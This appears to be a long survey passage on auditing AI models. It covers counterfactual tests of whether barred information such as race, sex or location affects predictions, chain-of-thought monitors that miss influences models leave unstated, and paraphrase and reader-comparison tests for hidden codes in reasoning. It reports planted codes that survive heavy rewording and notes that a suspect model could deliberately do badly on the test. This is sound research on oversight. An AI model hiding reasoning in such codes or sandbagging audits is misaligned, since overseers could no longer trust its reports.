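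AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Monitors that read a model's activations can detect reasoning that can't be found by reading its chain of thought, and a finding is good evidence when other methods confirm it. A monitor finding nothing is much weaker evidence, especially when the model is new or the behaviour is unfamiliar.

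In a reasoning model, a useful probe has to detect whether the model relied on a hint in its prompt, not just whether the hint can be recovered. If no probe can recover race from a lender's files, a model given those files can't use race. But a hint is supposed to be visible to the model, so a probe will probably find it in the activations whether or not it affects the answer. Similarly, race could be recovered from the chest X-ray models' features, but that didn't show that the models used it. To train a probe for reliance, researchers need examples in which they know the model relied on the hint, and to get those they have to change the hint and see whether the answer changes.

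## Testing whether changing the information changes the output

The simplest way to find out whether a decision depends on a piece of information is to change the information and see whether the decision changes. Economists have long tested employers this way. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out made-up résumés with randomly assigned names that were either stereotypically black or stereotypically white. Résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks. Qualifications can't explain the gap, because the names were assigned at random. American law uses a similar test. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 Supreme Court decision on sex discrimination at work, in which the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

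Models are easier to test than employers. An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would probably notice, so the economists compared averages. An auditor can give a model both versions of every résumé and compare the decisions pair by pair.

A paired test that changes only the protected attribute can miss proxies. If a lender has deleted the race column, the auditor has nothing to change. If the column remains but the model doesn't use it, changing it has no effect, even if the model relies heavily on postcodes. Swapping the names on résumés has the same weakness, because the addresses, schools and hobbies don't change.

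### Following the change downstream

In the earlier default-risk model, unlearning location left commuting distance in place. An auditor who changes only an applicant's location sees no change in the prediction and passes the model. CAFÉ, Mazhar and Galhotra's test, also changes whatever depends on location. It needs the model's predictions, some data, and a *causal graph*, a diagram of which features affect which. It doesn't need the model's weights or knowledge of the unlearning method.

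The test has three steps:

1. Choose two values for the barred feature. For a yes-or-no feature these are its two values, and for a number they are by default its 10th and 90th percentiles in the data.
2. Take a real applicant, set the feature to each value in turn, and recompute every feature that lies downstream of it in the graph.
3. Give the model both versions and compare its predictions.

Suppose an applicant lives 10 km from the city centre and commutes 15 km. In the data, commutes are on average 2 km longer than the distance from home to the centre, so this applicant travels 3 km further than expected, perhaps because of where their office is. CAFÉ keeps those 3 km when it changes the applicant's distance from the centre. At 5 km from the centre the commute becomes 10 km, and at 25 km it becomes 30 km. If the model predicts a default risk of 6% at 5 km and 10% at 25 km, the total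 effect of location for this applicant is 4 percentage points.

To measure the direct effect, CAFÉ changes the location but keeps the commute at 15 km. The model predicts 7% both times, so the direct effect is zero. The simpler test would have produced only this number.

To judge the whole model, CAFÉ averages the size of the total effect over a set $R$ of applicants:

$$I = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} \big|\tau_{\text{total}}(x)\big|,$$

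where $\tau_{\text{total}}(x)$ is the total effect for applicant $x$. Taking absolute values stops an increase for one person from cancelling a decrease for another. In its strictest form, CAFÉ flags the model if this average is reliably above zero. A model that ignores location and everything downstream of it gives both versions the same prediction, so its score is exactly zero even if CAFÉ has estimated the commutes badly.

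The auditor may also want to know which feature carries the effect. CAFÉ can measure the effect along one path from the barred feature to the prediction, called a *channel*, by recomputing only the features on that path and subtracting the direct effect. In one simulation by Mazhar and Galhotra, two channels had effects of +0.53 and −0.50 after unlearning. These nearly cancelled, so an auditor who tolerated a small total effect would have passed a model that still relied heavily on the barred feature. In another simulation, the average effect was 0.076 across the population but 0.39 for a group that made up a tenth of it.

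### How well CAFÉ works

Mazhar and Galhotra first tested CAFÉ on two simulated datasets, one about car insurance and one about monitoring patients, where they could calculate each feature's true effect on a model. They took pairs of features with different effects and checked how often CAFÉ gave the higher score to the feature with the larger effect. Guessing would be right half the time. CAFÉ was right for 92% of pairs in one dataset and 93% in the other, while existing checks averaged at most 71%.

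Existing checks did especially badly on models retrained from scratch without the barred column. These models kept 84% of the column's influence in the insurance data and 93% in the patient data, all of it through other features. Methods that measure only the model's response to the column itself reported zero influence for every one of these models. Checks based on correlation also made the opposite mistake, flagging up to 40% of the models that had no remaining influence.

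These comparisons favour CAFÉ somewhat, because it received the correct causal graph and the correlation-based checks were designed to measure something else. But the graph doesn't explain the whole advantage, because a standard statistical method that used the same graph found only half of the failures in the insurance data and 2% in the patient data.

The researchers then used the 1994 census data, for which nobody knows the correct graph. They trained a model to predict income and gave CAFÉ only a rough order in which the variables could affect each other, starting with demographics and ending with working hours and capital income. After retraining without the sex column, an estimated 94% of the influence of sex remained, mainly because the relationship column has categories for husbands and wives. After retraining without education, 32% of education's influence remained, and deleting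 occupation as well reduced this only to 27%. The exact percentages depend on the assumed order, but deleting one obvious proxy clearly did little.

A test on chest X-rays shows how this approach differs from using probes. A model predicted infiltration, a sign of lung disease, and was barred from using which hospital an image came from. The researchers rendered the X-rays in the style of two hospitals' scanners, which differed in contrast and in a faint grid pattern. In one version, the hospital determined the scanner style. Deleting the hospital label reduced the hospital's effect on the predictions from 0.219 to 0.037, and CAFÉ detected the remaining effect. Linear erasure with LEACE left an effect of 0.015.

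In the other version, hospital and scanner style were correlated only because they had a common cause, so changing the hospital would not have changed the image and the true effect was zero. CAFÉ estimated the effect as zero, but a linear probe could predict the hospital from the model's internal features with an AUC of 0.724. An auditor who relied on the probe would have failed a model whose predictions did not depend on the hospital.

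### When the reasoning carries the effect

A chain of thought can carry an effect, as commuting distance does. A detail in the prompt may change the answer directly, or it may change what the model writes, which then changes the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, by Bürger and colleagues, tests for such effects and then checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges them.

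In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reads up to 22 facts about a patient and chooses among ten thyroid conditions. Bürger and colleagues removed the sentence containing one fact, such as the patient's sex, and sampled a large number of answers with and without it. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of correct answers when the model has the fact and writes a CoT, and $p_{01}$ the share when it writes a CoT without having the fact. If $p_{11}$ is the larger of the two, then

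$$R = \frac{p_{11} - p_{01}}{p_{11}}$$

is the smallest share of the correct answers that the fact must have influenced. OpenAI's monitorability suite uses the same fraction for hints.

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time with the patient's sex and 42% of the time without it. Then $R = 0.18/0.60 = 0.30$, so sex influenced at least 30% of the correct answers. A second language model reads the CoTs that led to correct answers and finds that 3% of them use the patient's sex in the reasoning. (Repeating it in a list of the patient's details doesn't count.) The monitorability score is the share of CoTs that acknowledge the influence, $\pi$, divided by the share that should have done so at a minimum:

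$$M = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi}{R}\right) = \frac{0.03}{0.30} = 0.10.$$

$R$ is only a lower limit, so the model may use the information more often than $R$ indicates. For example, a model might rely on a laboratory result whenever it is available. If the model would reach the same diagnosis from other evidence half the time, $R$ is 0.5, even though the result influenced every answer.

Some researchers had suggested that monitoring fails mainly when a model doesn't need its CoT, because it can then choose an answer first and justify it afterwards. To rule out this explanation, Bürger and colleagues also calculated the score using only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a CoT. In the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases, but the CoT almost never mentioned it as a factor. The same was true of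 a note about whether the patient was taking thyroxine, which influenced at least 24%. On a second medical task with 48 possible diagnoses, the CoT also omitted much of the influence of age and sex.

The model might still have worked out most of the diagnosis in the CoT and taken the patient's sex into account only at the end. To test this, the researchers took CoTs that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the earliest point at which it had settled on an answer. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt, kept the reasoning up to that point fixed, and measured how much the answer changed. This direct effect was about 7% as large as the total effect for the patient's sex, and about 14% as large for the thyroxine note. Most of the influence therefore went through the reasoning. The patient's sex changed what the model wrote, but the model rarely gave it as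 a reason.

A patient's sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis, so this tests disclosure rather than bias. The method also can't identify facts that had no influence, so a model could get a perfect score by claiming that every fact mattered. The experiments took about 5,000 hours of GPU time. The largest model had 31 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the leading models would do better.

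### Decisions about applicants

The same method works for barred information, and several research groups have used it to repeat the economists' experiment on language models. They change a detail about an applicant, then check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with different names and told them not to discriminate. In simple prompts, these instructions almost eliminated the gaps between groups. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring black candidates over white ones and women over men. The racial gap was the reverse of the one in the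 2004 study. Removing the language about diversity from the company description made little difference.

In one of these settings, Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, recommended black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. Karvonen and Marks read its reasoning in these cases and found no mention of either.

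They also removed the names and used colleges as a proxy. Some résumés listed membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black, and others listed one at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the historically black colleges. This alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race, because the colleges also differ in prestige and other ways.

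Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed the models' activations instead of the résumés. The researchers used a separate set of prompts to find the direction $u$ in which a model's average activations differed between black and white people. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation $v$ with

$$v - (u \cdot v - b)\,u,$$

where $u$ has length 1 and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along that direction. After this edit, every activation has the value $b$ along the race direction, whoever the candidate is. They did the same for gender. The gap between colleges shrank to a low level, although the researchers had found the race direction without using any colleges. This suggests that the models did connect the colleges with race. It also shows more than a probe could, because changing the internal representation of race changed the decisions.

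The edit also reduced gaps from names, typically to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a percentage point for two of the four models and by 3.7 points for the worst-affected model.

Testers who choose the attributes themselves may miss some that matter. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, therefore had a language model read a few applications and suggest attributes that might affect the decision. Their software then wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and gave both to the model being tested. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions.

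Some decisions change by chance, so the researchers looked for an imbalance between changes in the two directions. Suppose they change the gender in 2,000 applications, and the decision differs between the two versions for 100 of them. If gender doesn't matter, about 50 of those should favour the woman. If 80 do and 20 favour the man, McNemar's test gives

$$\frac{(80-20)^2}{80+20} = 36.$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 36 is very strong evidence of an effect. But the effect is only 3 percentage points, since the women gain 60 approvals out of 2,000. Arcuschin and colleagues required stronger evidence for each attribute when they tested many, because otherwise some would have passed by chance.

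They called a bias *unverbalized* if the model cited the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring, they found unverbalized biases in favour of women in five of the seven models, and in favour of applicants with black-sounding names also in five. Most of these effects were 3 to 5 percentage points. The software also found biases that a tester might not have thought of, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications.

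Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high compared with their income, and approved the other on the grounds that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. A monitor who read either CoT alone would have found an ordinary financial argument. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

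The software checks only whether the CoT refers to the attribute itself. If a model rejects someone because of a hobby that is common in one ethnic group, the software records ethnicity as unmentioned, although a person who knew about the connection might recognise the proxy. Mentioning an attribute also doesn't mean the model has disclosed its influence. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' demographics but called them irrelevant to the loan, and the software counts this as mentioning them even if they affected the decision. The software found 85% of the biases that the researchers had secretly instructed a model to have.

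### Telling a model to ignore a detail

Developers often respond to such findings by telling the model to disregard irrelevant information. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested how this affects monitoring. They gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing remark that might push the model away from its usual choice, such as criticism of one airline's labour practices. A monitor told which remark to look for detected its influence in 16% of the cases where the model switched. When the researchers instead ordered the model to act on the remark and hide this, the monitor detected the influence in 62% of such cases, because models often mentioned the order in their CoTs.

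They then told the models to focus on practical matters such as price and timing, not on background details. The models switched almost as often as before, but detection fell from 16% to 5%. When models rated job applicants, a similar instruction lowered detection from 46% to 9% of the cases where a detail had shifted the ratings. The instruction had largely stopped the models from discussing the details, but the details still affected their choices.

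Detection improved when the model had to work out the remark from several facts. The researchers replaced a statement that an airline's parent company had underpaid its staff with a chain of facts, scattered through the prompt, linking the airline to a contractor that had withheld overtime pay. Detection rose from 12% to 51% on the remarks they could rewrite this way. A chain of six links was enough to require written reasoning from most models, but it took fifteen for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Detection also depended on the task. When models chose a software library for a programming job, the monitor caught 93% of the switches caused by casual remarks.

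### What the tests take for granted

CAFÉ can only follow paths that the auditor has drawn in the graph. If location affects a feature but the graph doesn't show it, CAFÉ leaves that feature unchanged. Mazhar and Galhotra recommend including doubtful connections, because a false alarm is safer than a missed failure. But a single wrong connection made CAFÉ flag 93% of the clean models in the insurance data and 80% in the patient data.

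An auditor without a causal graph can start from a decision and look at what would reverse it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) trains a second model to predict a person's gender from the permitted features. The method takes a woman whose loan application was refused by the lender's model and makes small changes to her permitted features until that model approves it. If the second model now predicts that the applicant is a man, approval may depend partly on resembling a man. This is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't distinguish a proxy from a good reason to lend, because raising her income, for instance, might change both the decision and the predicted gender.

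CAFÉ also deliberately ignores correlations that come from shared causes, which is why it gave the right answer in the second X-ray experiment. This suits a request to unlearn a feature, but it can cause trouble in fairness. Suppose a lender refuses everybody in certain postcodes, and an auditor tests for the effect of race. If the auditor's graph has an arrow from race to postcode, CAFÉ will flag the model. If the graph instead shows race and postcode both depending on where an applicant's grandparents were allowed to live, CAFÉ will report zero, even though this is a clear case of redlining. Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use, which requires both association and influence, would catch it under either graph.

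Removing a sentence from a prompt has a related problem. If a tester deletes the sentence stating a patient's sex but the notes also mention a pregnancy, a model can still infer the patient's sex. The answers with and without the sentence will then be similar, and $R$ will underestimate the influence of sex.

If a model's answers vary by chance, none of these tests can show that a particular answer depended on the barred information. Even at settings that remove the randomness, a small change to a prompt can alter one early word, and the rest of the CoT can then differ too. Bürger and colleagues therefore make claims only about the distribution of a model's answers. In the worked example, at least 30% of the correct answers depended on the patient's sex, but nobody can tell which ones. Similarly, some of the 63 decisions by Claude 4 Sonnet may have changed for reasons unrelated to race or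 gender, although chance does not plausibly explain the overall gap. This is a serious limitation for a rejected applicant who wants to know why.

### What it means to change someone's race

Some philosophers and legal scholars think paired tests of race and sex are mistaken because they seem to assume that we can change a person's race and leave everything else about them the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misunderstands what race and sex are. They compare it to trying to measure the effect of being Catholic separately from Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection. If all Catholics attended synagogue on Saturdays instead, we would be studying a different religion, because these practices and beliefs partly make up Catholicism and are not separate effects of it.

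Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. A standard causal analysis separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. They argue that holding the choice of department fixed therefore removes part of what the analysis is meant to study.

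Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, adds that calling an act discriminatory is partly a moral judgment, so a counterfactual test alone cannot identify discrimination. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that such tests might require an incoherent theory of what race is.

Weinberger (2023) argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that Bertrand and Mullainathan changed a signal of race, the name on the résumé, and not anyone's race. We can find out how employers respond to that signal without first settling what race is, but we do need to decide which features count as signals of race, which is partly a social and moral question. Weinberger also accepts that indirect proxies, as in redlining, are more complicated than names. Other researchers say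 that the experiments change the employer's perception of the applicant's race. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), this is the predominant view in research on causal inference, where people commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.

Mossé and colleagues give a different reply. They imagine a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can say it did so because the object was crimson or because it was red. Both explanations are true, and we don't need to change the object's redness separately from its shade. They argue that race is related to names, schools and neighbourhoods somewhat as red is related to its shades, so we change a person's race in the relevant sense by changing some of the features that make it up.

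This account works best when different ways of changing the information have similar effects. Language models don't fully satisfy this condition. In the hiring tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by between 2.8 and 5.1 percentage points, depending on how the researchers signalled gender, though some of that variation may be chance. An auditor therefore has to decide which features to change and should report that choice along with the result. Mossé and colleagues accept this, and consider it an advantage that their framework makes such choices explicit.

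The objection matters less for tests that make a well-defined change, such as moving an applicant to another town or deleting a hint from a prompt. Swapping a name is also a well-defined change, whatever race turns out to be. The objection matters more for CAFÉ's census test, because it recalculates a person's family role, job and working hours as though they had been of the other sex.

### Facts with no input to change

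A paired test needs an input that the tester can change. A fact learned in training is in the model's weights and usually doesn't appear in a question about it, so changing the question would test something other than the effect of changing the fact.

The equivalent experiment for unlearning would change the training data. Using invented authors like those in TOFU, researchers could train one model on a profile that gives an author's birthplace as Kuwait City and another on one that gives it as Taipei. They would then apply the same unlearning method to both, compare the answers, and repeat the procedure several times to allow for chance. If the two sets of models still answered differently, some information about the birthplace must have survived. This would come close to Deeb and Roger's definition, under which the weights should not depend on which version was true. Testing a fact that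 a large model learned in its original training would require retraining the model at least twice.

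## Testing whether the suspected carrier holds hidden content

Someone who suspects that a chain of thought contains a code often doesn't know what the code is about, so they can't change the barred information behind it. They can still experiment on the *carrier*, the text or feature that may convey the information. They can remove or reword the carrier and see whether the model does worse. They can also give it to two equally able readers, only one of whom could know the code, and compare how much it helps each of them.

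### Removing and rewording a chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran early versions of these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each CoT short at different points and asked the model for its answer. The full CoT changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, so the model's answers to the science questions were mostly fixed before it wrote anything.

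The researchers also planted mistakes in the CoT. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the CoT, the model went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. A model that ignored its CoT would have kept its original answer.

Accuracy alone may not show how much a model's answers depend on its chain of thought (CoT). On a set of logic questions, the CoT raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, because it changed right answers to wrong ones almost as often as the reverse. Yet the model's answers depended on the CoT more in this set than in any other except algebra.

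These tests show whether a model uses its CoT, but not whether a human could understand it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies a later version of these tests to CoTs that fail to mention a hint. It replaces the whole CoT with three dots and counts the original as faithful if the answer changes. A CoT that carried the model's reasoning in a code no human could read would also pass, because replacing it would change the answer.

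Paraphrasing the CoT comes closer to testing for a code hidden in its wording. Lanham and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the beginning of each CoT without seeing the question, then let the original model finish the reasoning. They left the end alone because it usually states the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit of the CoT did not seem to depend on its exact wording. Replacing the CoT with rows of dots removed the benefit, which suggests that extra computation without written steps wasn't enough to produce it in this model.

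### Anthropic's paraphrase tests

Rewording a model's text while it reasons can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to any hidden code. In an exploratory test at Anthropic, just asking a model to split its reasoning into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on mathematics by 7%. Roger (2025, *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*) therefore trained new models on reworded text instead.

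Roger collected 10,000 CoTs that had led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct answers in mathematics, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. Roger then trained one copy of the base model, which had not yet learned to reason this way, to imitate the original CoTs and another to imitate the paraphrases. If the originals had relied on a code in the wording, such as using a numbered list for one thing and a bulleted list for another, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. The two copies did almost equally well on new problems.

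In the discussion of the post, Roger estimated how much a code could still have contributed. Let $g$ be the gap in accuracy between the two copies and $s$ the share of the code that paraphrasing destroyed. If the loss is proportional to the share destroyed, the code contributed at most

$$E = \frac{g}{s}.$$

The gap was about 1.4 percentage points. If paraphrasing destroyed at least a fifth of any code, the code added no more than about 7 points, whereas the CoT as a whole added more than 50. A gap of 5 points in a future model would be much more worrying, because by the same calculation a code could add up to 25 points.

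Nobody knows the true value of $s$. One commenter pointed out that a paraphraser might change a code without breaking it, for example by always swapping numbered and bulleted lists. A new model could then learn the reversed code. Roger had tried to prevent this by asking for a standard style and letting the paraphraser's wording vary at random.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports using the same method to test for encoded content. In an April 2026 report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that paraphrasing that model's reasoning did not impair its mathematics either. Anthropic has little confidence that a CoT mentions everything important, but it concluded from this result that if the text doesn't mention a topic, the model is probably not using the text to reason about that topic in many steps.

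Unlike the 2023 model, recent Claude models benefit slightly from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3", so they can do some useful computation unrelated to the words. Anthropic considers this a smaller risk because such computation has to happen almost entirely in parallel, with no long chain of dependent steps.

### Codes that survive a paraphrase

Anwar and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing removes codes that researchers have planted. They used artificial loan applications in which the correct decision depended on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The applicants' finances alone predicted the decision only about 70% of the time. A model learned to summarise each application in a way that signalled nationality without naming it, and separately learned to decide from the summary.

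The model always decided correctly from its own summaries. The researchers then reworded the summaries, once with instructions adapted from Roger's and once with instructions to disrupt every possible code. The table gives the share of correct decisions after each rewording.

| How the summary signalled nationality | Light rewording | Heavy rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
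| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary, or sceptical one with invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Light rewording broke only the code that used active and passive voice. Heavy rewording weakened all four codes based on form, but it also damaged the facts in about 16% of the summaries checked. One summary, for example, changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount. Neither method had much effect on the last two codes, which consist of what the summary claims about the applicant. A paraphrase that preserves the meaning therefore preserves these codes.

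A drop in performance after paraphrasing can mean that the wording contained a code, or that the paraphraser lost something important. If performance holds up, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) adds that occasional paraphrasing can miss hidden reasoning if the model states the result in plain language before the next paraphrase. Choosing a paraphraser is also difficult, because a weak one may lose important details and a copy of the suspect model might cooperate with it.

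The planted codes were probably tidier than anything a model would develop in ordinary training, and a mathematical derivation leaves less room for slanted claims than a loan summary. Anthropic's results are still fairly good evidence that its models' mathematics does not depend on a code in the wording, but weaker evidence about codes in the meaning or about other kinds of task.

### Dropping or repairing a feature

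A lender can run a similar test by deleting a suspected proxy, retraining the model and comparing its accuracy. Take the earlier linear model, with one permitted feature $X$ and a barred variable $Z$. The model gives $X$ the coefficient $b + c\delta$, where $b$ is the feature's own contribution and $c\delta$ is the proxy effect. Deleting $X$ reduces the variance that the model explains by

$$(b + c\delta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

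This depends only on the sum $b + c\delta$, so a feature with $b = 1$ and no proxy effect produces the same loss as a pure proxy with $b = 0$ and $c\delta = 1$. A drop in accuracy therefore proves that the feature was useful, but not that it was useful as a proxy.

If accuracy doesn't drop after deleting a feature, another feature may be supplying the same information. A lender that records both an applicant's postcode and their nearest bank branch might delete either one without losing accuracy, even if both are strong proxies for race. Deleting both would reveal that they mattered, but the lender has to think of testing that pair.

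Repairing a feature is more like paraphrasing, because it tries to keep the useful content. Xu and Strohmer derive a general repair that makes data independent of a barred attribute while keeping as much usefulness as possible, under certain measures of usefulness. For a single number such as income, this kind of repair is simple. Let $r$ be an applicant's rank within their own group, $Q_z(r)$ the income at that rank in group $z$, and $p_z$ that group's share of the population. The repaired value is

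$$x' = \sum_z p_z\, Q_z(r).$$

Suppose two equally large groups have median incomes of 30,000 and 40,000 euros. The median applicant in each group gets a repaired income of 35,000 euros. Applicants keep their order within each group, but nobody can infer an applicant's group from the repaired income alone. The lender must know each applicant's group to calculate the repaired income.

The lender could then train one model with the original feature, one with the repaired feature and one with neither. Suppose their accuracies are 80%, 77% and 70%. Accuracy falls by 3 points when the feature stops revealing the group, and by another 7 when the model also loses the differences within groups. This resembles Roger's comparison, which also included models trained on empty CoTs.

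But the 3 points don't measure illegitimate use of the group. If people with higher incomes are better able to repay, the repair also removes some of that legitimate information, because income differs between the groups. Someone paraphrasing a text to remove a hidden code has the same problem when the code is in the text's meaning. In the linear case, putting $Z$ back into the regression, as Pope and Sydnor do, separates $b$ from $c\delta$.

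### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues' own method leaves the text as it is and changes the reader. They choose a task with known answers $Y$ and give each reader the question $X$, with or without the suspect text $T$. For the reader who may know the code, let $U_{\text{inf}}$ be the best average score that reader can achieve. The text's usable information for this informed reader is the improvement it brings:

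$$I_{\text{inf}} = U_{\text{inf}}(Y \mid X, T) - U_{\text{inf}}(Y \mid X).$$

They define $I_{\text{out}}$ in the same way for an outside reader, who should be equally able but not know the code. The *steganographic gap* is

$$\Delta = I_{\text{inf}} - I_{\text{out}},$$

and the normalised gap divides this by what the informed reader gained:

$$\tilde{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{inf}}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{out}}}{I_{\text{inf}}}.$$

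Suppose the text raises the informed reader's accuracy from 40% to 80%, but the outside reader's only from 40% to 50%. The gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means the outside reader's gain was three quarters smaller than the informed reader's.

To test a chain of thought, the researchers use the model that wrote it as the informed reader and a trusted model as the outside reader. Both must answer immediately, so they can't solve the problem themselves.

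In their first experiment, Anwar and colleagues created the difference between readers artificially. Two copies of one model read the same CoTs, but the second copy's version had some words in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with every word in cipher.

They then trained models to track a series of coin flips in codewords. The first model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the second could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. When the outside reader knew no codewords, the normalised gap was 0.70 for the first model and 0.92 for the second. When the first model read the second's text, the gap was only 0.29, even though two of the words were unfamiliar to it, just as two were to the outside reader of the first model's text. Knowing part of the code evidently helped it guess the rest. When the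 reader was identical to the writer, the gap was about zero.

The result also depends on what the readers have to find out. In one mathematics test, the gap was close to zero because the letter cipher leaves digits unchanged, so the outside reader could still get the answer. The researchers also inserted remarks into some CoTs suggesting that the model knew it was being evaluated. When the readers had to detect those remarks, the gap rose sharply as more words were enciphered. An auditor who only checks whether a CoT helps with the official task could miss a hidden message about something else.

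On the six loan codes, including the two that survived heavy rewording, the informed reader was 27 to 52 percentage points more accurate than an outside reader trained on ordinary summaries. The comparison can work on those two because it doesn't require separating the code from the meaning.

### Finding a suitable outside reader

The 52-point lead came from the code that used capital letters, and much of it was spurious. The outside reader had learned from short bullet-point summaries, so it had trouble with the longer coded ones. When the researchers had it first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which cut the lead to about 35 points. A style can thus look like a code if the outside reader isn't used to it.

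A difference in ability between the readers can also distort the gap. A weaker outside reader may fail to follow openly stated reasoning, which produces a gap even when the text contains no code. It may also gain more from the text because it knew less to begin with. When Anwar and colleagues used a smaller model as the outside reader, some gaps for mostly readable text were negative.

Readers can also have more in common with the model that wrote the text than the researchers intended. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and asked other models to recover a secret input from it. Outside readers based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than readers based on the newer GPT-5. Models from the same family may find each other's ciphers easier to read, although stricter safeguards in GPT-5 could also explain the difference.

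The gap also shrank as the outside reader got more time to think about the coin-flip texts, because it worked out what "Sun" and "Moon" meant more often. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several outside readers. A gap that persists with very capable readers is better evidence of a code than one that disappears when the reader improves.

A developer may have no trusted reader as capable as its best model. An older model is easier to trust but usually weaker, while a copy of the new model might be able to decode the hidden content. The suspect model could also deliberately do badly on the test to make the gap look smaller. Doing this well requires guessing how much the outside reader understands, so auditors can make it harder by using several readers and keeping their identities secret.

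Even with ideal readers, the gap can't detect reasoning that never enters the text. If a model solves a problem in its activations, its CoT may help neither reader, leaving both gains close to zero. The gap also misses the tutor's omission of a pupil's guess from an otherwise readable derivation, because the text contains no code that an informed reader could use.

### Models that never saw the forgotten data

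Unlearning researchers similarly compare an unlearned model with a reference model trained from scratch without the forget set, such as the classifier trained without the unusual aeroplanes.

For individual records, this is a sound reference. The weights of the reference model, $\Theta_R$, depend only on the retained data $R$ and on chance, so once we know $R$, they tell us nothing more about the forgotten records $F$:

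$$I(\Theta_R; F \mid R) = 0.$$

The reference is sound only if the deleted record did not influence the retained data. If a bank keeps a table of district default rates calculated before the deletion, a model trained on that table still learns a little from the deleted record.

Xu and Strohmer's criterion is closely related to this standard, and an auditor can check it without a reference model. They prove that a model retrained on the retained data would meet the criterion unless its predictions changed too abruptly with small changes in the data.

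For features, a model retrained without the deleted data can be a misleading reference. A deleted record is absent when the model makes a prediction, but every new applicant still has a location, which can affect the prediction through their commute even if the model was trained without the location column. An unlearned model that perfectly matches the retrained one has the same fault. Mazhar and Galhotra therefore treat retraining as a suitable standard for records but not for features.

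A better reference for a feature has to describe how the model should behave when the feature changes. Mazhar and Galhotra require that changing the feature not affect the prediction, a standard that ignores correlations that come only from a shared cause. Xu and Strohmer use a stricter standard, which requires the output to be statistically independent of the feature. In the loan example, income correlates with location only through a shared cause, so a model that uses income could meet the first standard but fail the second.

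### Using the gap on unlearned models and proxies

Anwar and colleagues tested the gap only on written text, so applying it to unlearned models is an extrapolation. The unlearned model could serve as the informed reader, the reference model as the outside reader, and some related training material as the text. Siddiqui and colleagues' aeroplane experiment fits this pattern, since retraining on other images raised the unlearned classifiers' accuracy by almost 50 points and the reference model's by almost nothing. The gap is therefore almost 50 points, and the normalised gap is close to 1.

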